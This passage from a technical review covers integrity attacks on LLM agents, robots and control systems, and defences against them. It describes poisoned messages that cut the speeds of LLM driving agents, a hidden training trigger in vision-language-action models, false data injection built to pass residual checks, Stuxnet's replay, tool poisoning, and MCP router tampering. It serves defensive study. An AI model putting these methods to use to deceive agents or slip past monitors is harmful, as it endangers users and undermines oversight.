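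*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on the traffic between a robot and a model in the cloud. In its example, the model sends a cleaning robot a command to stop, and the attacker replaces it with a command to continue. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lists similar dangers for each link between the robot, a nearby computer and the cloud, but it is a threat analysis and does not measure how often an attack would work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classifies one study of such interception, *From Prompts to Motors* (2025), as an experiment.

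There is less evidence about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Research on these models has focused on attackers who alter what the camera sees or what the model learns. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), for example, describes a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the model during training and later activates by starting the robot with its joints in a particular position. The joint readings in this attack are genuine, so experiments of this kind do not measure the effect of changing a reading on its way to the model.

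### Poisoned messages in agentic vehicles

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, December 2025) combines a threat analysis with two small experiments. Eslami and Yu use "agentic vehicle" to mean a car in which AI agents interpret the user's wishes and help to choose how it drives. In their proposed design, a personal agent turns the user's wishes into goals, and a driving strategy agent proposes manoeuvres. A safety check with fixed rules then rejects proposals that break physical or legal limits.

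Eslami and Yu rated 15 threats, including communication poisoning, in which an attacker inserts false or misleading messages into the channels the agents use to coordinate. They scored each threat from 1 to 4 on its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the agents' goals, then added the four scores for a total between 4 and 16. "Agency" in the table means how much the AI agents can plan and decide for themselves.

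| | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driver | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Autonomous vehicle | 8 | 12 | 14 |

These totals are based on the judgement of two researchers rather than on measurement, so a score of 12 does not mean twice the danger of a 6. They reflect a reasonable expectation that a false message matters more when the agents make more of the decisions and no person is driving.

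In one experiment, Eslami and Yu falsely told agents running on Llama 3.1 that roadworks had reduced the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. The false information came from a roadside unit, which transmits traffic information to passing cars. In one highway case, the proposed speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h. On a residential street, where the false text mentioned community initiatives, it fell from 45 to 9 km/h. The safety check accepted these speeds because they were within its physical limits.

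In the other experiment, a false note planted in the personal agent's memory said that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. Target speeds across eight situations fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. Neither experiment used a car or a real radio link. The results show how one model responds to false text after it has arrived, and the roadside test covered only four situations. However, the experiments expose a weakness in the proposed safety check, which treats a low speed as safe even though a slow car on a highway can endanger the traffic behind it.

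### Why consistent false readings pass the residual test

In Eslami and Yu's roadside test, the agents had nothing to compare the false speed limit with. Electricity grids are better protected because they have more meters than they strictly need and a model of how the readings should fit together. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), which expands a 2009 paper, shows how an attacker can still get past this protection.

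Let *x* be the unknown state of the grid and *z* the list of meter readings. In a simplified, linear model of the grid,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and *e* contains the ordinary measurement errors. The control centre calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The matrix *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. To find bad readings, the centre calculates *Hx̂*, the readings expected if *x̂* were right. The *residual* is the distance between *z* and *Hx̂*, and a residual above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

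Now suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹(*H*ᵀ*WH*)*c* = *x̂* + *c*

and the difference between the readings and their expected values is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The false readings agree with each other exactly as well as the true ones did before the attack, so a lower threshold would not help.

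In the simplest example, two equally accurate sensors measure the same position. *H* is then a column of two ones, and the estimate is the average of the two readings.

| | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 10.0 and 10.2 | 10.1 | about 0.14 |
| Add 5 to both | 15.0 and 15.2 | 15.1 | about 0.14 |
| Add 5 to the first only | 15.0 and 10.2 | 12.6 | about 3.39 |

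If each sensor has a typical error of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.196 gives a false alarm in 5% of unaltered measurements. At this threshold, the attack on both sensors passes and the attack on one fails. An attacker with access to only one sensor could still exploit the tolerance for ordinary errors. For instance, raising the first reading from 10.0 to 10.47 gives a residual of about 0.19, just under the threshold, and moves the estimate from 10.1 to about 10.3. Liu, Ning and Reiter call this broader class of attacks generalised false data injection.

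The number of readings an attacker must control depends on *H*. With *m* readings and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 readings can always make some undetectable change, because the remaining readings are too few to determine all the unknowns. In the example with two position sensors, the attacker must control both. In a large grid, most meter readings depend on only a few of the unknowns, so an attacker may need far fewer than *m* − *n* + 1. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, changing the estimate of one chosen unknown by a specific amount required access to only 10 meters in most cases.

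The attack is still difficult to carry out. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes often and which normally only the control centre has, and must tamper with meters that are often in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter warn that attacks based on the linear model may have limited impact on large grids, where this approximation is less accurate.

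A controller that acts on a moving system can also check new sensor readings against predictions based on previous readings and its own commands. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, examined an attacker who tries to destabilise such a system by falsifying the readings of some of its sensors. The attacker has to plan the false readings carefully, because sudden abnormal ones would trigger the failure detector.

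### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

An attacker who can't calculate convincing false readings can replay real ones. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli describes an attacker who records sensor readings while a system is running steadily, then replays them while interfering with the system. He compares this to intruders who replay old footage from a security camera. Because the readings came from the real system, they agree with one another even if the attacker doesn't know *H*.

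Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known example. According to the control-system specialist Ralph Langner, who analysed its code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values from the system that protected the centrifuges. It then replayed them in a loop to operators and automatic alarms while it closed valves and let pressure build up.

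Stuxnet ran inside the industrial controller, between the sensor inputs and the plant's own control program, rather than on the link to the control room. The control program therefore received the recording too. If the controller had signed its reports, the signatures would have been valid on the false values, as SROS2's protection was on the false readings from the Franka arm.

### A secret signal in the commands

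Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defense against replay attacks in 2009, the year before security researchers discovered Stuxnet. In this technique, now called *physical watermarking*, the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks the sensor readings for its effect. Recorded readings contain the response to an earlier signal, so they don't match the current one. The signal resembles a nonce in a message protocol, except that it comes back through the physical system's response.

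A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that each command shifts the next reading by the commanded amount, and that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. The controller adds a random signal *s* with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it subtracts the predicted reading, including *s*, from a genuine reading, only noise remains, with a variance of 1. With a replayed reading, the difference is

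*s*(old) − *s*(new) + noise

The two signals are independent, so the variance rises to 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. One reading is not enough to reveal this increase. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the replay about 89% of the time with 100 readings and about 27% of the time with ten.

A random signal worsens control by moving the system away from the best position the controller could otherwise hold, or by making the controller work harder to keep it there. In the example, doubling the signal's standard deviation to 1 raises the detection rate with ten readings from 27% to about 81%, but also quadruples the variance of the unwanted movement. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) developed the approach further for industrial control systems, with countermeasures that trade control performance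 for a higher probability of detection. An operator may accept less precise control in a water tank but not in a surgical robot.

An attacker who can read the commands as they are sent and knows how the system responds can defeat the check. In the example, this attacker would read *s*(new) and include it in the false reading, so the difference would again contain only noise. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, shows that attackers with a model and access to some inputs and outputs can already defeat *passive* checks, which only analyse the data that arrives. A random signal makes the attack harder only if the attacker can't read it in time. The controller therefore has to protect its commands from eavesdropping as well as alteration.

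Shen and colleagues' attack appears to meet both conditions. Their code intercepted the commands for the Franka arm and ran them in a simulator, which produced the false readings. A random signal added to the commands before the code intercepted them would also have moved the simulated arm, and its effect would have appeared in the false readings if the simulator was accurate enough. Shen and colleagues did not test this defence.

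The check also does little against an attacker who adds an offset to live readings instead of replacing them. The altered readings still contain the system's response to the signal, which shows that they are connected to current events but not that their values are right.

### When the observation is an image or a text

The residual test assumes that someone knows *H*, that ordinary errors are small and of a known size, and that there are more readings than unknowns. Camera images break the first two assumptions. The relation between a scene and its pixels is not linear, and nobody can list every state the scene might be in. A harmless change of lighting can alter more pixels than an attacker needs to, so the distance between two images is a poor indicator of an attack.

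For text, the main problem is often a lack of redundancy. The payment agent receives one invoice with one account number. With a single reading of a single unknown, the estimate equals the reading, so the residual is zero whatever the attacker writes. A second copy would reveal a mismatch, but the agent couldn't resolve it by averaging, because the average of two account numbers is meaningless.

Without a known *H*, the attacker also has no formula for a change that is certain to go unnoticed. This does not protect an agent that makes no comparison at all, as in Dorzhiev's test.

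A secret random signal works only if it produces a physical response. It could in principle work with a camera pointed at a robot arm, because a small extra movement of the arm would change the image. The method has no direct equivalent for an agent that pays invoices, because varying its payment orders doesn't change the invoices. Replay is more convincing in a steady process, such as a centrifuge running at constant speed, where any 21 seconds of readings look much like any other. If the robot is moving, an old image soon stops matching its route.

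Part of an image may still follow a known model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses the joint readings, the robot's geometry and the camera's position to calculate where the robot should appear in the image. A mismatch with the actual image reveals a misleading pattern an attacker has placed in the scene. The defence relies on the joint readings being independent of the camera. An attacker on the bus might change both, as Shen and colleagues did when they derived the arm's joint readings and final image from the same simulated movement. This is the same idea as adding *Hc* to the meter readings, with a simulator in place of the matrix.

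## Signing each message and binding it to its request

The residual test compares readings with one another, so it cannot help the payment agent, which has only one account number. A signature that only the invoice reader can produce lets the agent detect that someone changed account A to account B on the way. But a message with a valid signature can still be old, intended for another recipient or an answer to a different request, so the protection depends on what the signature covers.

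### Authentication codes and signatures

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. The sender and the recipient both hold the key *k*. For a message *m*, the sender computes

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

and sends *m* and *t* together. The recipient receives *m′*, computes MAC(*k*, *m′*) with its own copy of the key, and accepts the message only if the result equals *t*. HMAC-SHA256, a common choice, produces a tag of 256 bits. An attacker who changes the account number without knowing *k* has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of guessing the new tag.

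A *digital signature* uses two keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key:

*s* = Sign(*k*private, *m*)

Verify(*k*public, *m′*, *s*) = valid or invalid

The difference between a MAC and a signature matters if the parties later dispute an order. If the payment client and the agent share a MAC key, the client could compute a valid tag for an order that the agent never gave. The client can therefore rely on the tag itself, but cannot use it to prove to the company's bank or auditor that the agent gave the order. A signed order can serve as that proof because the client cannot produce the agent's signature.

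Signatures also need fewer keys. If each pair of components has its own MAC key, *n* components need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 190 for 20 components. With signatures, each component needs one key pair. A company might reasonably use MACs between its own invoice reader and agent, and signatures for messages that enter or leave the company.

A valid tag or signature proves that someone with the key computed it over exactly these bytes, but not that two programs will interpret the bytes the same way. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's test, a signature from the model's provider would have exposed the gateway that rewrote a tool call, but not the disguised text that the models copied into their own calls.

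The program around the language model has to hold the key and check the tag, since the model only processes text. If a router lies between that program and the model, an attacker at the router can still alter the data after the check.

### A protected reply, field by field

Suppose the payment agent requests the contents of invoice 1042 from the reader. The tag covers all eight fields of the reader's reply. To see what each field does, assume that all the company's components share one key and number their sessions, calls and messages from 1, so the same numbers recur in different places.

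| Field | Value | Attack that returns without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Invoice reader | The agent sends the same call to the reader and to an archive of old invoices. The attacker delivers the archive's answer as the reader's. |
| Recipient | Payment agent | A test copy of the agent asks the same question about practice data. The attacker delivers the reader's answer to the live agent. |
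| Session | 12 | The agent restarts, begins counting again and repeats its question. The attacker delivers the answer from before the restart. |
| Call identifier | 3 | The agent asks twice whether an invoice is unpaid. The attacker withholds the first answer and delivers it as the second, after the payment. |
| Hash of the request | Hash of "read invoice 1042" | The attacker changes the request to invoice 1043. The reader's genuine answer about 1043 arrives as the answer about 1042. |
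| Sequence number | 5 | The reader sends a long invoice in parts. The attacker delivers the first part twice and withholds the second, which contains a credit note. |
| Expiry | 10:02 | The attacker holds the answer back until the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. |
| Body | 4,180 euros to account A | The attacker changes A to B. |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two different requests with the same hash is practically impossible. The call identifier can't replace the hash, because the altered request for invoice 1043 keeps the same identifier. The hash would also have exposed the false answer in JFrog's attack on oatpp-mcp, because it would not have matched the hash of the client's own request.

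Some of the fields overlap. If every pair of components has its own key, the key already identifies the sender. If session identifiers are long and random, an answer meant for the test agent won't match the live agent's session. Designers can therefore drop some fields, but the protection then fails if someone later reuses a key or replaces the random identifiers with a counter.

The sender also has to mark where each field ends. If it just joins the values, session 12 with call 3 and session 1 with call 23 both produce the string "123", so the same tag would be valid for both.

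The agent's order to the payment client needs the same protection, except that the order starts an exchange, so it has no earlier request to refer to. The client's receipt should include a hash of the order, so that an attacker can't pass off one payment's receipt as another's.

### Missing messages and failed checks

A tag cannot guarantee that a message arrives, so an agent that repeats an order because the receipt is missing may still pay twice. The usual solution is to give each payment its own identifier and include it in every attempt. The client carries out the first order it receives with that identifier and answers later ones with the stored receipt. The agent can then repeat the order safely, although an attacker who drops every message can still prevent the payment.

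MCP lets a server state in a tool's description whether a call is safe to repeat, using a field called *idempotentHint*. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says in a blog post that such fields are only hints, and that a client must not trust them unless it trusts the server. An attacker who can alter an unsigned tool description could mark a payment tool as safe to repeat, misleading any client that relies on the field.

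An expiry time lets the receiver reject late messages only if its clock roughly agrees with the sender's. The limit has to allow for ordinary delays, so an attacker can still delay a message up to that limit.

When a tag is wrong or missing, the program should discard the message before the model reads it. Passing the message on with a warning would put account B into the agent's history, where it could influence later decisions. The program also shouldn't fall back on an unsigned source, because an attacker who can't forge a signature could still damage one to make the agent accept unsigned data.

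If a message fails its integrity check, the program should stop the payment and alert a person, without relying on the model to respond. Agents normally handle errors differently. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, advises clients to show the model any error from a tool so that it can correct its call and try again. That is sensible for a badly formatted date, but after a failed integrity check the model might look for the account number in an old email.

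If an agent stops whenever a message fails its check, an attacker can halt it by damaging messages, but that attacker could halt it anyway by dropping them. Stopping may also be dangerous in itself when the action can't wait as a payment can, for example when a car is driving on a motorway. Such a machine needs a safe fallback that its designers chose in advance and that doesn't depend on the rejected data.

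The check must also be impossible to bypass. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), the guarantee that every action was authorised depends on three assumptions: a correct check lies on every path to an action, the keys are intact, and the action that runs is the one that was checked. The book is a conceptual preprint with no experiments, but its assumptions are a useful test for real systems. For example, a payment client that also accepts orders through an unprotected maintenance interface would violate the first assumption.

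### What MCP and A2A authenticate

MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 leaves out much of the protection in the eight-field message.

| What a recipient may want to verify | What MCP provides |
| --- | --- |
| Client | Authorization is optional. Where a server uses it over HTTP, every request must include an access token. |
| Server | TLS verifies the server's address when the client connects over HTTPS. |
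| Tool definition | The listed fields include no signature. |
| Tool result | The listed fields include no signature. Clients should check that structured results have the declared format. |
| Link between answer and request | Both have the same identifier, but the answer contains no hash of the request. |

The format check would reject a result without an account number, but account B has the same format as account A.

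The rules for access tokens are stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to verify that a token was issued for that server, and forbids it to accept or pass on any other. A malicious tool server therefore can't use a token it has received at the company's bank. But the token isn't tied to the content of the request, so an intermediary that decrypts the traffic can change the request and leave the token in place.

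The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains. This eliminates the kind of identifier that JFrog managed to predict. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns a *handle*, an ordinary string that the model includes in later calls, and a predictable handle could bring back the same weakness. The specification advises servers with authentication to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. Without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and valid for a limited time.

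These rules will take time to reach users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes support as still rolling out across its products. Older clients and servers will presumably remain in use.

In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its abilities, its address and the login methods it accepts. Version 0.3, from July 2025, added an optional signature for the card. A client that requires the signature can detect a changed address or a false description, as in Sotiropoulos's example of an agent registered under a copied description. Version 0.3 defines no signature for the agent's later messages or results, which rely on TLS and on login data in the HTTP headers.

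### Signed tool definitions

Most proposals for adding signatures to MCP concern tool descriptions. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) addresses *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker offers a tool under a trusted tool's name and description, and *rug pulls*, in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it.

Under ETDI, the provider signs the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. It also stores a hash of the approved definition. If a later definition has a new version number or different content, the client asks the user for approval again.

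This works against a copied tool, because the attacker can't sign with the real provider's key. It is weaker against a rug pull. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information, while its provider keeps the same version number. The new behaviour is in code on the provider's server, so the definition need not change and the old signature stays valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's interface description. That would reveal a change in what the tool accepts or returns, but not a hidden search that leaves the interface unchanged.

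ETDI's sample code also doesn't specify whether a client should allow, warn about or block an older version of a definition. An on-path attacker could replay an old definition with a genuine signature, perhaps from a version with a known flaw. Blocking older versions by default would be safer.

For the payment agent, ETDI can verify that the invoice reader's description comes from the right provider. ETDI doesn't sign the reader's answers, so an attacker can still change account A to account B in them. Two later proposals, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) and *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), also focus on the tool server or its manifest, the file that describes it.

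### Signing HTTP messages and binding tokens to a key

Developers can sign the answers themselves using HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024 as RFC 9421. It lets the sender of an HTTP request or response choose which parts to sign, such as the address, selected headers and a hash of the body. The signature can also contain a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce. A server can include parts of the request in the signature on its response, which ties the response to that request cryptographically, as MCP's matching identifier does not.

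A signature that covers only the address and the date is valid under the standard but leaves the body open to change. The recipient must keep its own list of parts that a signature has to cover, and reject any message whose signature omits one. For MCP, the list should include certain headers, because a server can have clients copy tool parameters into them so that network equipment can route requests without reading the body. If the signature covers only the body, an attacker can change the copies in the headers.

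The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses *bearer tokens*, which are access tokens that work for anyone who presents them. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief with a copied token can send "requests that appear legitimate to resource servers", and recommends tokens that expire quickly.

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449), the client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client signs a statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce this statement. RFC 8705 achieves a similar result by tying the token to the client's TLS certificate.

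Such a token would have blocked ToolJack's use on a second machine, provided the private key could not leave the first. DPoP doesn't require hardware that keeps the key on the machine, so the developer has to arrange that separately. Malware on the first machine might still use that hardware to sign. DPoP's statement also doesn't cover the request body or any of the response, so it can't replace a message signature.

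MCP's list of authorization standards includes neither DPoP nor RFC 8705. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that a client's credentials are now bound to the authorization server that issued them. This stops a client from reusing them with another authorization server, but doesn't tie them to a device.

### The measured cost of authenticating every message

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) built and timed AttestMCP, an extension that authenticates every MCP message. It adds the server's identity, a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC-SHA256 tag to each message. Each server also has a certificate, a signed statement of its identity and the MCP functions it may use.

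The median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check the certificate for the first time, and 2.4 milliseconds when it had stored the result. Ordinary MCP messages took a median of 12.4 milliseconds between local programs and 23.7 milliseconds over HTTP, so the first check adds a noticeable delay, though a small one compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Computing the tag took 0.3 milliseconds. Maloyan and Namiot list parts that account for 4.6 of the 8.3 milliseconds and 0.7 of the 2.4, but don't explain the rest.

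AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% in tests with 847 attack scenarios. This is poor evidence for message authentication, because the attackers controlled a tool server or planted text in what it retrieved, and did not alter messages in transit. A malicious server can compute a valid tag for its own false answer. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest reductions to two other parts of AttestMCP, one that asks the user for permission before data passes between servers and one that labels prompts that come from a server. For these figures, they also assumed that users read every request for permission carefully. No comparable measurement seems to exist for an on-path attacker facing signed MCP messages.

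The format lacks some of the eight fields. The published example contains no recipient or request hash, and the paper doesn't explain how the client and server agree on their shared key. The format's replay protection also has a gap on busy connections. The client stores the last 1,000 nonces from each server and accepts messages up to 30 seconds old. If a server sends more than about 33 messages a second, the client may discard a nonce while its message is still valid, and an attacker could then replay that message.

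Maloyan and Namiot examined the December 2024 MCP specification, under which servers declared their functions in an opening handshake. The July 2026 revision removed that handshake, so AttestMCP would need some redesign, although the message tag doesn't depend on the handshake.

### Stolen keys and keys from other organisations

A thief who has the invoice reader's key can sign a message naming account B, and the message will pass every check on its eight fields. Keeping the key in hardware can reduce the risk, but the company also needs a way to *revoke* the key, which means telling every recipient to stop accepting it.

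Maloyan and Namiot propose to revoke a compromised certificate within four hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise, with clients receiving updates every hour. A payment agent could lose a lot of money in four hours. The certificate in their example is valid for a year, so a client that never receives the update might trust a stolen key for months. Certificates that last a day or an hour would limit the damage without a revocation list, but the issuer would always have to be available.

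An administrator can issue and revoke keys within one company, but communication between companies requires a decision about whom to trust to certify them. Maloyan and Namiot considered a single central authority, a web of trust in which users vouch for one another, and a federation. They chose the federation, in which companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would each certify servers for their own products and recognise one another's certificates. No single failure would then affect every user, but each authority would depend on the others to certify servers carefully.

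The issuer also has to establish who is asking. The operator of a commercial server would prove control of its internet domain. The maintainer of an open-source server would use a package registry account and also pass an identity check. The account alone would be weak evidence. In the LiteLLM incident, the attacker had a working token for publishing the project's packages.

A client's first contact with a server is also hard to protect. AttestMCP records which servers have used signatures and warns the user if one stops, but it has no record for a new server. While most servers remain unsigned, users will probably keep the setting that accepts them with a warning, so an on-path attacker can remove the signature from a new server's first message. Of the 127 installation guides that Maloyan and Namiot surveyed, 73% had users run a server's code directly from a GitHub address without verifying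 it.

Agents need identities too. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, observe that agents now choose their own names, which nobody verifies. They propose a registry that issues credentials showing who built an agent, which code it runs and who authorised it. Such a credential could let a supplier's agent prove that it acts for the supplier, but the company would still have to decide whether that agent may change a bank account.

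### When the signer is dishonest

The hardest case is a sender that holds its own valid key and sends false data, as the malicious code in Shen and colleagues' robot arm did under SROS2. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a similar case for MCP. Like the payment agent's invoice reader, their tool extracts text from documents, and it carries a valid signature from its publisher. Hidden code in the tool saves data from these documents and later adds it to a request to an outside service the tool is allowed to use.

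The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and internet addresses a tool may reach. It blocked a direct transfer to a forbidden address when its network controls were active. The hidden transfer succeeded in all three trials under each of seven configurations, because MCPGuard-Dynamic checks where data goes and this transfer went to a permitted address.

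Aun and colleagues respond by restricting the data the tool holds. For each call, their system starts copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, and the system discards it after the call. The researchers detected no leak in 153 attack runs, while other defences and a reduced version of their own system leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

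This defence limits what a dishonest tool can disclose but doesn't stop it from falsifying its output. Even a fresh copy has to receive the invoice to read it, and it could still report account B under a valid signature. The payment agent would detect this only by checking the account against a source that the reader doesn't control.

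## Verifying an intermediary that must read the data

A signature over exact bytes works as long as nobody between the sender and the recipient has a good reason to change them, but a model API router often does. Suppose the model orders a payment of 4,180 euros to account A, and its provider signs the response. The company's software expects OpenAI's format, so the router rearranges the fields and removes one that the software doesn't recognise. The order still names account A, but the signature no longer matches. If the payment client rejects the order, the supplier goes unpaid, but if it accepts orders with invalid signatures, a dishonest router can replace account A with another account.

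Even a careful translation between API formats changes the bytes. In Google's Gemini documentation, *Thought signatures* shows the same tool call with its arguments as a structured object in Google's own format and as a string in the OpenAI-compatible one. HelixML's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes how translating between these formats can break an honest service. Gemini attaches an encrypted value to a tool call and requires the client to return it with the tool's result. When requests went through OpenAI-compatible proxies, the first call worked but the next request failed. HelixML fixed its own product by storing the values.

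The router has to read at least the model's name to choose a provider, so the company and the provider can't prevent tampering by encrypting everything between them. Two alternatives are to run the router in an attested enclave or to have the provider sign only what the client executes.

### Running the relay in an enclave

An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer that even the operating system cannot read or modify. The hardware computes a *measurement*, a hash of the program loaded into the enclave, and signs a document that contains it. *Remote attestation* means using such a document to show someone elsewhere which code a machine is running.

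*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this to a router called AEGIS. The enclave contains only the code that terminates the client's TLS connection, passes on requests and responses, and holds the list of permitted provider addresses. The operator's ordinary machine, the host, still handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account. The host and enclave communicate through 18 fixed fields, none of which can carry message content or a network address. The host can therefore pick a destination from the enclave's list but cannot add one.

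client —(TLS)→ enclave —(TLS)→ provider

The host transports the data on both connections but has only the encrypted form. On the client's computer, a small program called the sidecar checks the enclave before it sends any request:

1. The sidecar sends the enclave a nonce.
2. The enclave returns a document signed by the hardware platform. It contains the measurement *m*, the nonce *n* and a hash *h* of the certificate that the enclave uses for TLS.
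3. The sidecar checks the platform's signature and confirms that the enclave is not in debugging mode.
4. It sends the request only if *m* is the measurement it expects, *n* is the nonce it sent, and *h* matches the certificate on the current connection.

The first comparison in step 4 exposes a modified relay, and the second exposes an old document that the host has replayed. The third ties the connection to the measured code. Without it, the host could act as the TLS endpoint itself, read everything, and pass on a genuine document from an enclave elsewhere. After the check, the sidecar accepts only that certificate for the rest of the session.

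The client also needs to know which measurement to expect. The operator publishes the relay's source code with build instructions that always produce the same program. The client or its coding agent then reviews the code, builds it and computes the measurement. The operator must also record each release in a public log, so it cannot secretly give one client a different version.

AEGIS avoids the problem of translation by forwarding the body of each request and response byte for byte, so the company's software would have to use the provider's own format. A relay that also converted formats could run in an enclave, and some existing gateways work this way, but the client would have much more code to review. By one counting method, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code and the nearest open-source gateway has 10,434.

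The protection also covers only one intermediary. One of the three services the researchers connected to AEGIS was another router, OpenRouter, which could still read the requests and change the responses. The researchers propose that an AEGIS relay also require attestation from the next router, but their prototype doesn't do this.

### What the prototype costs

The researchers built AEGIS on Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's cloud, and gave the enclave two virtual processors and 3 GiB of memory.

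| Measurement | Median added time |
| --- | --- |
| Small request | 5.7 ms |
| Small request, same relay without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB request | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request | 183 ms |
| Start of an attested session | 12 ms, once |
| First word fragment of a streamed answer | 19.5 ms |

A company that uses a router already has the delay of a relay, so the enclave itself adds about 2 milliseconds to a small request. This is hard to notice because complete requests to real providers took a median of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. The enclave delays large requests more because it has to encrypt and move every byte, so an agent that sends many screenshots would be slower. The researchers measured the request-size figures with a local test server, to exclude variation between providers, and with a slightly different version of the relay.

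In a separate test with the three real services, all 600 requests succeeded, and the median time with up to 16 simultaneous requests stayed within 20% of the time for a single request. Sixteen simultaneous requests is a light load for a commercial router, so the test provides little information about how much hardware a large operator would need.

### Security tests and what the client must still trust

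In the AEGIS researchers' tests, all four router attacks that Liu and colleagues described, including command rewriting and credential theft, worked against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. This follows largely from the design, since the host has no readable text to rewrite or search.

The tests in which the host misbehaved in other ways are more informative. When the host named an unknown provider, the relay refused the request. When the researchers replaced the enclave's certificate after the check, the sidecar ended the connection. They also used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on an abstract model of a protocol. It confirmed the intended properties, and removing any one of the protocol's checks broke those properties.

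The accompanying proofs assume that the relay forwards data unchanged. This assumption is supported by a set of tests and the relay's small size, 851 lines. To test whether a client could review the code, the researchers planted ten faults in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the original code. Ten faults is a small sample, and a malicious operator would hide a fault more carefully. The 851 lines also exclude the operating software and the tools used to build and run the enclave, which the client must trust or review separately.

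Attestation also requires trusting the hardware maker, which for the prototype means trusting Amazon to sign measurements only of programs that its machines have loaded. The researchers excluded physical attacks and *side channels*, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or memory use. This exclusion is serious because earlier researchers extracted keys from Intel's enclaves. An attacker who obtained an enclave's TLS key could read and alter the traffic while every check still passed.

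The host also learns the size and timing of each message. Researchers have reconstructed parts of AI assistants' encrypted answers from these patterns. A router operator is well placed to try this because it can collect examples through its own provider accounts. The attack threatens the secrecy of the invoice more than the correctness of the payment.

AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest. If the provider returned an order for account B, the relay would deliver it unchanged. An attacker who compromised a certificate authority could also issue a false certificate for the provider's address, and the enclave would accept it. The host can still block requests, and it can misstate a client's usage because AEGIS does not protect billing records.

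### A signature on what the client executes

Luo and colleagues leave the router's code alone and have the model's side sign each tool call. Their system, sign-c, reduces a response to an *execution contract*, which consists of the tool calls in order (each with its identifier, name and arguments) and the reason the model stopped. It puts the contract in a standard form before hashing it, so changes in spacing or field order don't change the hash. For the payment order, the contract contains the amount and account A, but not the model's explanation of the payment.

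Let *c* be the tool calls in the response, *q* the request, *s* the session and *t* the turn. The signer computes

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

where κ puts the data into standard form and *H* is a hash function. It signs *b* and sends the signature with the response. A program beside the agent, called a shim, computes *b* again from what it sent and received, and lets the agent run the call only if the two match and the signature is valid. An order changed to account B fails because κ(*c*) is different. A genuine order from an earlier turn fails because *t* is different.

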